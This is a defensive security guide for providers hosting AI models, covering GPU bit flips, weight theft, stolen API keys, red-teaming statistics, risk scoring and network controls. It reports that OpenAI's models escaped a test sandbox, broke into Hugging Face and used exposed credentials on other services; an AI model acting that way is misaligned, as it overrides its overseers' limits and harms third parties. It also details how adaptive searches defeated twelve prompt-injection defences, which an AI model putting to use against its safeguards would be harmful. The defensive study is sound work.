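For a weight of 0.01, e is 8, or 01000 in binary. If the first bit flips, e becomes 11000, or 24, and the weight grows by a factor of 2^16, from 0.01 to about 655. The model adds up thousands of small products at each step, and one number that large outweighs the rest. Flipping the last bit of m would change the same weight by less than 0.1%, too little to notice. In the *GPUHammer* experiments, a single well-placed flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

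That first attack could flip only about two bits in each bank of memory, or 16 per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found 114,488 per gigabyte on the same type of card, an A6000, and 377,552 on an A5000. The increase on the A6000 is about 7,000 times, which is enough to undermine the main defence. The paper's figure of up to 23,500 times compares the A5000 with the earlier result on the A6000.

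That defence is an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each block of data so that the memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on, and it was enough against the earlier GPU attacks because they flipped so few bits. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, across four types of card. ECC can't repair two flipped bits in a block, and it may not detect three.

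They then attacked an A6000 with ECC on and caused, on average, one error an hour that the card couldn't repair. Each such error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. NVIDIA classes a card as defective after nine of these errors in one bank or 512 in total, so the provider might also lose some hardware to a persistent attacker. Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker could gain full control of the system despite ECC. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

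As with LeftoverLocals, the attacker must run a program on the victim's GPU. Lin and colleagues tested four types of workstation card, all with GDDR6 memory. The largest language models usually run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, HBM, and these results don't show whether the attack works there. The most exposed model may therefore be a small private one that a provider runs on cheaper, shared cards. The provider should also check whether ECC is on, because Lin and colleagues rented three of the four types of card from a cloud company that gave them no way to enable it.

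ECC is still worth having because the card counts the errors it repairs, and a sudden rise in that count on a shared GPU could warn the provider before the attacker flips two bits in the same block.

### Stealing the weights

An operator can replace a ruined model with a clean copy but cannot undo a theft. At least one model that was among the most capable of its time has been stolen, and arguably two have, according to the RAND (2024) report that grades attackers from OC1 to OC5.

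The same report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them, for example by finding a less secure copy. Another four are physical break-ins, attacks on suppliers, bribing or pressuring employees, and less common methods such as eavesdropping. The last category is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine learning software as well as extraction and distillation. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems of some kind.

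Strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. This matters when a cloud company hosts another developer's closed model. Even if the developer guards its own copy extremely well, a thief could target the copy on the provider's machines, which depends on different staff, buildings and suppliers.

RAND also defines five security levels, one for each category of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND doesn't prescribe a level for any particular model, so the last column of the table is a judgement about where a provider might start.

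| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds | Models it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Standard cloud security, multifactor login, access logs | Copies of open-weight models |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews | Private models that are cheap to replace and contain nothing sensitive |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Very few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security | Expensive closed models; models fine-tuned on private records |
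| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers | Closed models with dangerous capabilities |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Storage with no network connection, eight independent layers | Models whose theft would threaten national security |

For an open-weight model, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, since anyone can download another. The provider still has to keep people from altering the copy it serves. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters for the insurer's fine-tuned model, because SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, and an employee who copies those weights also takes whatever the model has memorised from the claim letters.

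SL5 is hard to reconcile with hosting because a hosted model has to answer outside requests, so its weights can't be kept on an isolated machine. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable and called for more research into how to meet it for models in commercial use. A provider that hosts such a model should tell the developer that it can't promise protection from a determined state.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much the upper levels achieve. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unrealistic. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, even though large models take up terabytes and are slow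 to copy. Most agreed that insiders are a danger and that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, is promising.

These opinions date from before AI agents had broken into a large company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws as well as stolen credentials, and they continued the attack for days. The feasibility scores in RAND's report may therefore be too low for digital attacks by less capable groups. The feasibility of attacks that involve bribery or a physical break-in has probably changed less.

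A developer also has secrets that aren't in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that go into building a model, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some of these secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting them is mostly the developer's problem, but a cloud provider may learn some of them when the two companies' engineers work together to make a model run faster.

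### Stolen keys and resold access

A thief who wants only to use a model can steal a customer's credentials instead of the weights. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described an attack it called "LLMjacking", in which the attackers took cloud credentials from a website running outdated software. They checked which of ten AI services the credentials gave access to, and used a program that would let them sell that access without showing buyers the credentials.

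Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day on Anthropic's Claude 2, and later raised its estimate to over $100,000 for Claude 3 Opus. Both figures assumed that the thieves used as much as the accounts allowed, so they are upper limits and not actual bills. Both models are also long out of date. A provider can make the same calculation for any current model:

maximum loss per day = tokens allowed per minute × 1,440 × price per token

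An account that can produce 100,000 output tokens a minute can run up at most $3,600 a day in output charges at $25 per million tokens, or $38,880 at GPT-5.5 Pro's price of $270 per million. A stolen key for the invoice classifier would be worth much less to a reseller, because few customers would want access to it.

The trade has continued since Sysdig's report. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it later called Storm-2139, alleging that its members used customers' exposed credentials to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. They allegedly altered what the service could do and resold access to others, who made harmful images. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the alleged members. Besides leaving the victim with a bill, resale makes the buyers' misuse appear in the victim's account, so a ban on that account punishes the wrong company. Distillers and customers in banned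 countries can use resold keys in the same way.

AI agents can find exposed keys too. In its review of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

A stolen key may also give access to more than the model. If the insurer's key can manage files as well as send prompts, a thief could download the claim letters the insurer uploaded for fine-tuning. A key that can only send prompts to one model limits the loss to charges for using that model and whatever the model can reveal.

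### What to record for each model

The table separates what belongs on each model's fact sheet from what the provider can deal with once, in the baseline.

| Exposure | Depends on the model | Depends on the platform alone |
|---|---|---|
| Server flaws | Which server and version it needs; file format; whether it accepts images or video | How quickly the provider installs fixes; who can reach the server |
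| Escape from another customer's container | Whether it shares machines with uploaded models | The version of the container software |
| Leftover data and bit flips | The type of GPU; whether other tenants can run programs on it | Whether the provider clears memory and turns on ECC |
| Weight theft | Whether the weights are public; what they cost; what they can do or reveal | Staff access, buildings and suppliers |
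| Stolen keys | Price, usage limits and demand from resellers | How customers store keys; what each key can do; alerts about unusual bills |

For the e-mail assistant, the provider's main concern here is the shared GPUs, where another tenant might read other people's e-mails or interfere with the model. For the invoice classifier, the provider should concentrate on weight theft and on flaws in the software that decodes suppliers' scans.

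## Testing the model and writing its threat profile

Once analysts have decided which attack classes apply to a model, testers need to measure how well those attacks work on it. They should test the model as customers will use it, with the same version, system prompt, reasoning level, filters and tools. The provider then records the results in the model's threat profile, along with who could carry out each attack, how likely and harmful it is, and what the provider has decided to do about it.

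Some attack classes have their own tests, such as timing a cache from two accounts or measuring membership inference at a low false-positive rate. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are harder to test because an attacker can write anything, so no list of test attacks can be complete.

### Fixed tests, automated search and human testers

The easiest test is to send the model a fixed set of known attacks and count how many succeed. The provider can repeat the test after every change to check whether the new version has become weaker. But the attacks are often public, and the developer may have trained the model or its filters on them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models and some simple filters with a large hand-picked set of attacks. The filters stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts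 that called for a lot of reasoning consistently got past them. A fixed test can reveal weaknesses like this one, but a good result shows only that the model resists the attacks on the list.

A harder test is an automated search, in which a program keeps changing its attacks based on the model's answers. It may need hundreds of queries for each goal, more than a fixed test.

Human red teams, people hired to attack a system, cost the most but are also the most likely to find an attack that nobody has written down. The provider should tell them which defences it uses, since a determined attacker may find out anyway and the test should cover that case.

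Agents with tools need to be tested in a separate copy of the system, with invented mailboxes and no route to the internet. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a provider shouldn't assume that a test environment will keep a capable model from escaping just because it's called a sandbox.

Somebody also has to check the scoring, because automated attackers often learn to get high scores without achieving the real goal. In one experiment, an attacking model scored well by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. Automatic graders also miss attacks that worked, so people should read a sample of the attacks marked as failures as well as those marked as successes.

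### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

That experiment comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough comparison of fixed and adaptive tests so far. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The defences fall into four groups:

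- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of it with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording that a program has tuned against known attacks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to look for attacks.
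- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a different task, and suspects an injection if the agent makes the same tool calls both times.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. For most of the injection defences, they used an automated search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads messages and uses tools. One language model wrote new attacks based on earlier attempts, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. For other defences, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model over many sessions. In each session, the model made five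 attempts and received the result after each one. They used gradient-based attacks only against RPO.

The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack with the automated search. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
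| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and its successes took a median of 58 queries. A provider that had run only the standard attack would have concluded that the model was safe. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

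The other five defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, itself a trained model, from 5% to 96%. Reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attack got the model to do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy, and the defence never detected the attack.

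The search beat MELON even when the attacking model had no information about how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios by finding text that happened to affect only the real run. When the researchers told the attacking model about the defence, it wrote instructions that applied only to the real task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the details of a defence secret may therefore give a provider some protection, but not much.

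Human attackers did even better than the search. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded each time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This is partly due to the number of people, since the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the search. But the collective result is more relevant to a provider whose endpoint is open to the public.

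The tests favoured the attackers in some ways. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and let the search use the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They also left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because that design alone would make the attacks fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited range of tasks, but the study gives no reason to think that adaptive attacks would break them too.

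### Later tests

Other researchers have independently broken some of the same defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded every time against both released Circuit Breakers models. It differed in only three ways from the attack that the defence's creators had used. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites two other teams that defeated StruQ, one with success rates close to 100% on one benchmark.

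*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. It tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, mostly to extract secrets that the model held. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't show that output filters also stop jailbreaks, because code can detect a known secret much more reliably than it can recognise dangerous advice.

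Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call takes effect. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but they used a small, weak model and a single handwritten attack template, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might do better. They also point out that most of the evidence for defences of this kind still comes from fixed tests, the same kind of testing that made the 12 earlier defences look strong.

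### What no successes can show

Suppose a provider sends 300 attacks and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%.

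A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of succeeding at least once. A provider could therefore see no successes in 300 tests and still face an attacker who will probably get in within a day. To be 95% confident that 200 attempts give an attacker at most a 5% chance of getting in, the provider would need to see about 11,700 test attacks fail in a row.

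The same formula shows why an imperfect defence may still be worth having. In one scenario from the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 6 attempts for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. People still beat MELON, but 173 suspicious requests give the provider far more chances to notice and block the account.

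Real attempts often aren't independent, and assuming they are can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 30 prompts sent ten times each. If the model nearly always gives the same response to the same prompt, the provider has learned little more than it would from 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, and Narisetty and colleagues quote measured rates of 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those two rates would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some scenarios were easy and the attacks succeeded early, while other scenarios resisted repeated attacks. In such cases it is better to count scenarios than attempts. Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack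 on Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios. This gives an upper bound of 3/129, so attacks might still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios within the ten attempts allowed.

The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because each attempt has a better chance than the one before. An attacker who finds a working attack can also reuse or share it. Many of the 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter were variations on earlier attempts, so they are weaker evidence than 15,000 independent failures, which would give a bound of 0.02%.

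More importantly, the bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Testers could not have predicted how well the search would work on GPT-5 Mini from any number of failures by AgentDojo's standard attack. The provider should therefore record how the testers chose their attacks as well as how many they sent.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

Most providers can't deal with every weakness at once, so they usually score each threat by its likelihood and potential harm. Microsoft's guidance on AI security risk assessment says that likelihood depends mainly on whether attackers can reach the model and whether suitable techniques are available. It suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and red teamers agree on the ratings.

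Microsoft's example table rates extraction as high likelihood and low impact, and poisoning as low likelihood and high impact. Microsoft offers these ratings only as a starting point, and they would be quite wrong for some hosted models. Extraction could do serious commercial damage to the developer of a closed frontier model, but it hardly matters for an open-weight one.

OWASP has a more detailed method for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In version 0.8, OWASP starts from a flaw's ordinary severity score on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

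uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

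In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant. The base score is 2.1 because the assistant only gives inaccurate answers. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1. In a case like this, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the original flaw would make little difference. The uplift is a useful addition to ordinary scoring because the same flaw can get very different scores in two deployments.

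The method is less helpful for choosing what to fix first, because seven of OWASP's ten examples end up in the "Critical" band, compared with three before the uplift. The mitigation factor can also lower a score from 10 to 6.7, or "Medium", if the protection counts as strong. OWASP requires strong protection to be validated under realistic conditions. Given the results for the 12 defences, a provider should claim the lower factor only if the protection has survived adaptive attacks. The method is also of little use for a classifier that takes no actions.

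A much older objection applies to most scoring by likelihood and impact. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that risk matrices, the grids that combine the two ratings, can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose that low likelihood means under 10% a year and medium means 10% to 50%, while medium impact means £100,000 to £1 million and high means over £1 million. Many companies number the levels from 1 to 3 and multiply them. A 9% chance of losing £9 million then scores 1 × 3 = 3, and an 11% chance of losing £110,000 scores 2 × 2 = 4. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although its expected loss is £12,100 and the first's is £810,000.

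Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the more likely risks are less harmful. Threats to hosted models often follow this pattern. Attempted jailbreaks happen constantly and mostly do little harm, while thefts of weights are rare and very harmful.

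In a reply to Cox, Talbot defends matrices but agrees that people should use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. He complains that Cox's paper contains only one table defining levels of impact, that the table is a poor example, and that the paper doesn't define levels of likelihood properly. Better definitions would help raters agree with each other, but they wouldn't prevent the error in the example above, where the definitions are already clear. A later review in the oil industry journal JPT concludes that some of the flaws in matrices can be corrected, while others look more problematic.

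*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. This is good advice where the data exist. But there are so few known thefts of a frontier model's weights that a figure such as 0.7% a year would be a guess.

A reasonable compromise is to use levels that each cover a factor of ten, and to add the points instead of multiplying them. For likelihood, one point could mean a 0.1% to 1% chance of a serious incident in a year, two points 1% to 10%, and three points anything higher. For impact, one point could mean a loss of £10,000 to £100,000, with each further point meaning ten times as much, up to four points for £10 million to £100 million. Adding the points is then roughly equivalent to multiplying the probability by the loss.

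If the estimates are in the right bands, a risk that scores two points higher than another can't have a smaller expected loss. When the scores are one point apart, the lower-scoring risk can still have an expected loss up to ten times larger, and when they are equal, the expected losses can differ by up to a factor of a hundred. Analysts should compare risks directly in both cases. Losses should include harm to people outside the company, and since that is hard to express in pounds, the profile should also describe it in words.

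### Three invented profiles

No Starch Press' *AI Threats* says that a threat profile should describe the system, rank the threats by severity and probability, set out realistic attacks and recommend what to do about them. A provider with many models also needs to know how strong the evidence is, who is responsible for each decision and when each entry in the profile stops being valid. Together, these requirements give each entry 11 fields, and the profile has one entry for each attack class that applies to the model.

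The evidence field should give the test date, the configuration, the number of attempts and whether the attacks were adaptive. "Passed red-teaming" alone is useless to later readers. The owner should be someone with the authority to carry out the decision, and the remaining risk is the score the provider expects after the owner does so.

The table has one entry for each of three invented models, with invented test results. Alder is a closed frontier model. Birch is an open-weight language model that customers can fine-tune. Cedar is a classifier trained on records from a cancer clinic, so even the fact that someone's record was in the training data is sensitive.

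| Field | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Alder 3.2 | Birch 12B, release 2 | Cedar 1.4 |
| Deployment | Public API with hidden reasoning, web browsing and e-mail tools; separate machines | Customers fine-tune it with their own code on shared GPUs | One hospital's private endpoint on dedicated hardware; returns a label and a precise score |
| Attack class | Indirect prompt injection | Attack by another tenant on the same machine | Membership inference |
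| Attacker | Anyone whose web page or e-mail the model reads | A customer who runs code in a fine-tuning job | A member of hospital staff, or someone with a stolen key |
| Precondition | The model can act on outside text without approval | The two customers share a GPU or host machine that has a flaw | The attacker already has the patient's record and can see the score |
| Evidence | 0 of 300 fixed attacks worked; adaptive search broke 9 of 60 scenarios within 200 attempts each | No data leaked between accounts in 300 tests; error correction was off on a quarter of the cards | At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 4% of the training records |
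| Score (likelihood + impact) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Decision | Reduce before launch | Reduce within 30 days | Reduce, with the hospital's agreement |
| Owner | Head of agent services | Head of the GPU platform | Security lead for the hospital's account |
| Remaining risk | 3 + 3 = 6; some injections will still work | 1 + 4 = 5; unknown flaws may exist | 1 + 3 = 4; staff can still query the model |
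| Expiry | 31 January 2027 | 30 April 2027 | 30 April 2027 |

Alder's results show why the fixed test isn't enough. An analyst who saw only the 300 fixed attacks might have given injection one or two points for likelihood, but the adaptive search broke 15% of the scenarios. For Cedar, flagging 4% of training records is significant because the same test wrongly flags only 0.1% of outside records, which makes a training record 40 times as likely to be flagged.

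The next table gives the scores for all the main attack classes.

| Attack class | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Out |
| Distillation | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3, for customers' versions | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Jailbreak | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Out |
| Weight theft | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4, for customers' versions | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Attack by another tenant on the same machine | Out | 2 + 4 = 6 | Out |
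| Poisoning and backdoors | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Leaks of training data | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Evasion | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Resource exhaustion | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Alder's highest scores come from its ability to send e-mails after reading a stranger's text and from its hidden reasoning, which rivals want. Neither concern applies to Birch, which has no built-in tools and whose original weights are public. A customer might still connect Birch to a mailbox, so the analyst has kept prompt injection on Birch's list with a lower score.

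A jailbreak is more likely to succeed on Birch than on Alder, but its total is lower for Birch because anyone can already run a copy of Birch without the safeguards. Alder's safeguards are the only thing preventing an attacker from using abilities that aren't available elsewhere.

Birch's main danger is that the provider lets customers run their own code next to other customers' jobs, where they could attack the shared hardware. If the provider accepted only training examples and ran its own code, this score would fall sharply, even though the model would be the same.

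Cedar has few possible attackers because only one hospital can reach it. Its threats have low likelihoods but fairly high impacts, since a leak would expose patients and a wrong classification could delay someone's treatment. On a single list for the whole platform, Cedar's top threat would rank below Alder's third. A provider that worked strictly down that list might never address Cedar's threats, which is a good reason to give each model its own owner and deadlines. The scores also depend on the provider's choice to measure in pounds, and a patient might reasonably disagree with the ranking.

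### When to repeat the analysis

The expiry date is only the latest time at which somebody should look at an entry again. The AI Controls Matrix asks for a review of each model's security at least every six months, and Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment "annually or bi-annually". Alder's injection entry expires sooner because both the model and the attacks on it change quickly. Five kinds of event should also reopen the analysis before the expiry date:

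1. A new version of the model. The provider should repeat both the fixed and the adaptive tests, since newer versions are sometimes weaker against a particular attack. A new system prompt, filter or reasoning setting calls for at least the fixed tests.
2. A new tool or data source. If Alder gained the ability to make payments, the provider would have to test injections that try to misuse that ability, and the impact score might rise even if the success rate stayed the same.
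3. A change in what the API returns. If Birch's API began to return probabilities for text that customers supply, it would become easier to find private training data in fine-tuned copies. If Cedar's API stopped returning scores, membership inference would become harder.
4. A newly published attack. The provider should try it on every model that meets its preconditions, including models from other developers, and add it to the fixed set if it works on any of them.
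5. An incident, whether on the provider's own platform or at a similar company. Investigators should check whether the profile included the route the attacker used. If it didn't, the analysts who wrote it may have made the same omission for other models.

The list of events should also cover changes in where the model runs, such as a move to shared GPUs. OWASP warns that combinations of agents, tools and workflows can create risks that nobody sees when examining each part separately. For example, a model that reads strangers' e-mails may become much riskier once it can also display web links. The reviewer should therefore look at all the changes since the last full analysis, not only the latest one.

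Most events don't require a completely new analysis. Someone can search the precondition fields for whatever has changed and repeat only the affected tests. This works only if the provider knows about the change. A developer may update a closed model without changing its name, so the contract should require notice of every update. Running a small fixed test each day would help catch any updates the developer forgets to report.

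## From the threat profile to network, API and hardening decisions

A threat profile protects a model only if someone uses it to change how the model runs. For each attack in the profile, the provider looks for a control that removes the attack's precondition or at least makes the attack require more resources. It then checks how strong the evidence is that the control works and how much the control would burden honest users.

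Membership inference works on Cedar, the invented classifier trained on a cancer clinic's records, partly because its API returns a precise score. The provider could return only a label and a confidence of "high", "medium" or "low". To see whether this helps, testers would repeat the test that identified 4% of the training records. Doctors who use the exact score to decide which patients to see first would lose it, so the hospital should have a say in the decision.

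Removing an attack's precondition is usually better than trying to recognise the attack. If Alder, the invented frontier model, can't send an e-mail without the user's approval, an injection can't make it do so, however it is worded. A filter would have to recognise every new wording.

The same reasoning rules out some controls. OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends controls against stealing or copying a model only if the model isn't publicly available, so they don't apply to the original weights of Birch, the invented open-weight model.

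### Network controls

A private endpoint accepts requests only from a particular customer's network. If Cedar has one, a thief who steals the hospital's key can't use it from outside the hospital's network. The drawback is small, though staff who work from home have to connect to that network first. A private endpoint doesn't suit Alder, which is meant to be open to the public.

Segmentation divides the provider's network into parts and blocks unnecessary traffic between them. An inference server needs to accept requests from the gateway, for example, but it doesn't need to accept connections from the machines that process uploaded datasets. Segmentation limits how far an intruder can move after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Customers hardly notice it, but the provider's engineers have to maintain the rules.

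Models with tools need limits on what those tools can reach. A tool that looks up orders can be restricted to a short list of permitted addresses. A browsing tool needs access to the whole web, but it can run on a separate machine with no route to the provider's internal systems. It is harder to stop data from leaving through the browsing tool, because a web address can contain a customer's private text. One solution is that, after the model has read a user's e-mail, it can open only search results and links that the user supplied, though this slows some legitimate research. The provider also has to check routes other than web requests, such as DNS lookups.

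### Limiting how fast weights can leave

The size of a large model makes it slow to steal if the network allows only a little data out. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described limits of this kind, known as egress bandwidth controls, on the systems that hold its weights. The time a thief needs is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second

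Suppose Alder's weights take up 2 terabytes. Birch has 12 billion weights, which take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Cedar's weights might take up 400 megabytes.

| Rate allowed out | Alder (2 terabytes) | Birch (24 gigabytes) | Cedar (400 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 19 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 32 minutes | 32 seconds |
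| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 5.3 hours | 5.3 minutes |

At the lowest rate, security staff would have more than two weeks to notice someone copying out Alder's weights, but only about five minutes for Cedar's. A cap therefore does almost nothing to protect a small model, and Cedar's provider should rely on restricting who can read the file.

The cap also has to apply to the whole environment. If each of 100 machines may send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls them all can take Alder in 4.4 hours. A thief can also compress the weights first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would make Alder's file a quarter of the size and cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6, though the stolen copy would probably be slightly worse.

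Outbound bandwidth is harder to cap on the servers that answer requests than on the store that holds the weights, because those servers have to send data out. Text needs little bandwidth, though. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second and sends each one in a 200-byte message uses 16 megabits a second. At that rate, sending 2 terabytes out through that server would take over 11 days. A model that produces video needs far more bandwidth, so the provider would have to rely more on checking what kind of data is leaving.

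Anthropic called its caps "preliminary" and gave no figure. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to take the weights unnoticed. Anthropic also found that setting the caps forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to problems.

Anthropic combined the caps with two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. These measures were among more than 100 new controls aimed at criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. Their scope excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A provider that borrows these controls for Alder should record the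 same exclusions in the remaining-risk field.

### Keeping the weights secret from the host

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or moving, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping a program's memory encrypted with keys that the chip holds and the operating system cannot access. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. A developer whose closed model runs on another company's machines can withhold the key to the weights until it has checked the attestation.

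The attestation doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that in NVIDIA's design, a protected virtual machine holds the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the inference server inside that machine is already past the encryption. Confidential computing also doesn't protect against jailbreaks or distillation, because those attackers use the API as ordinary customers do.

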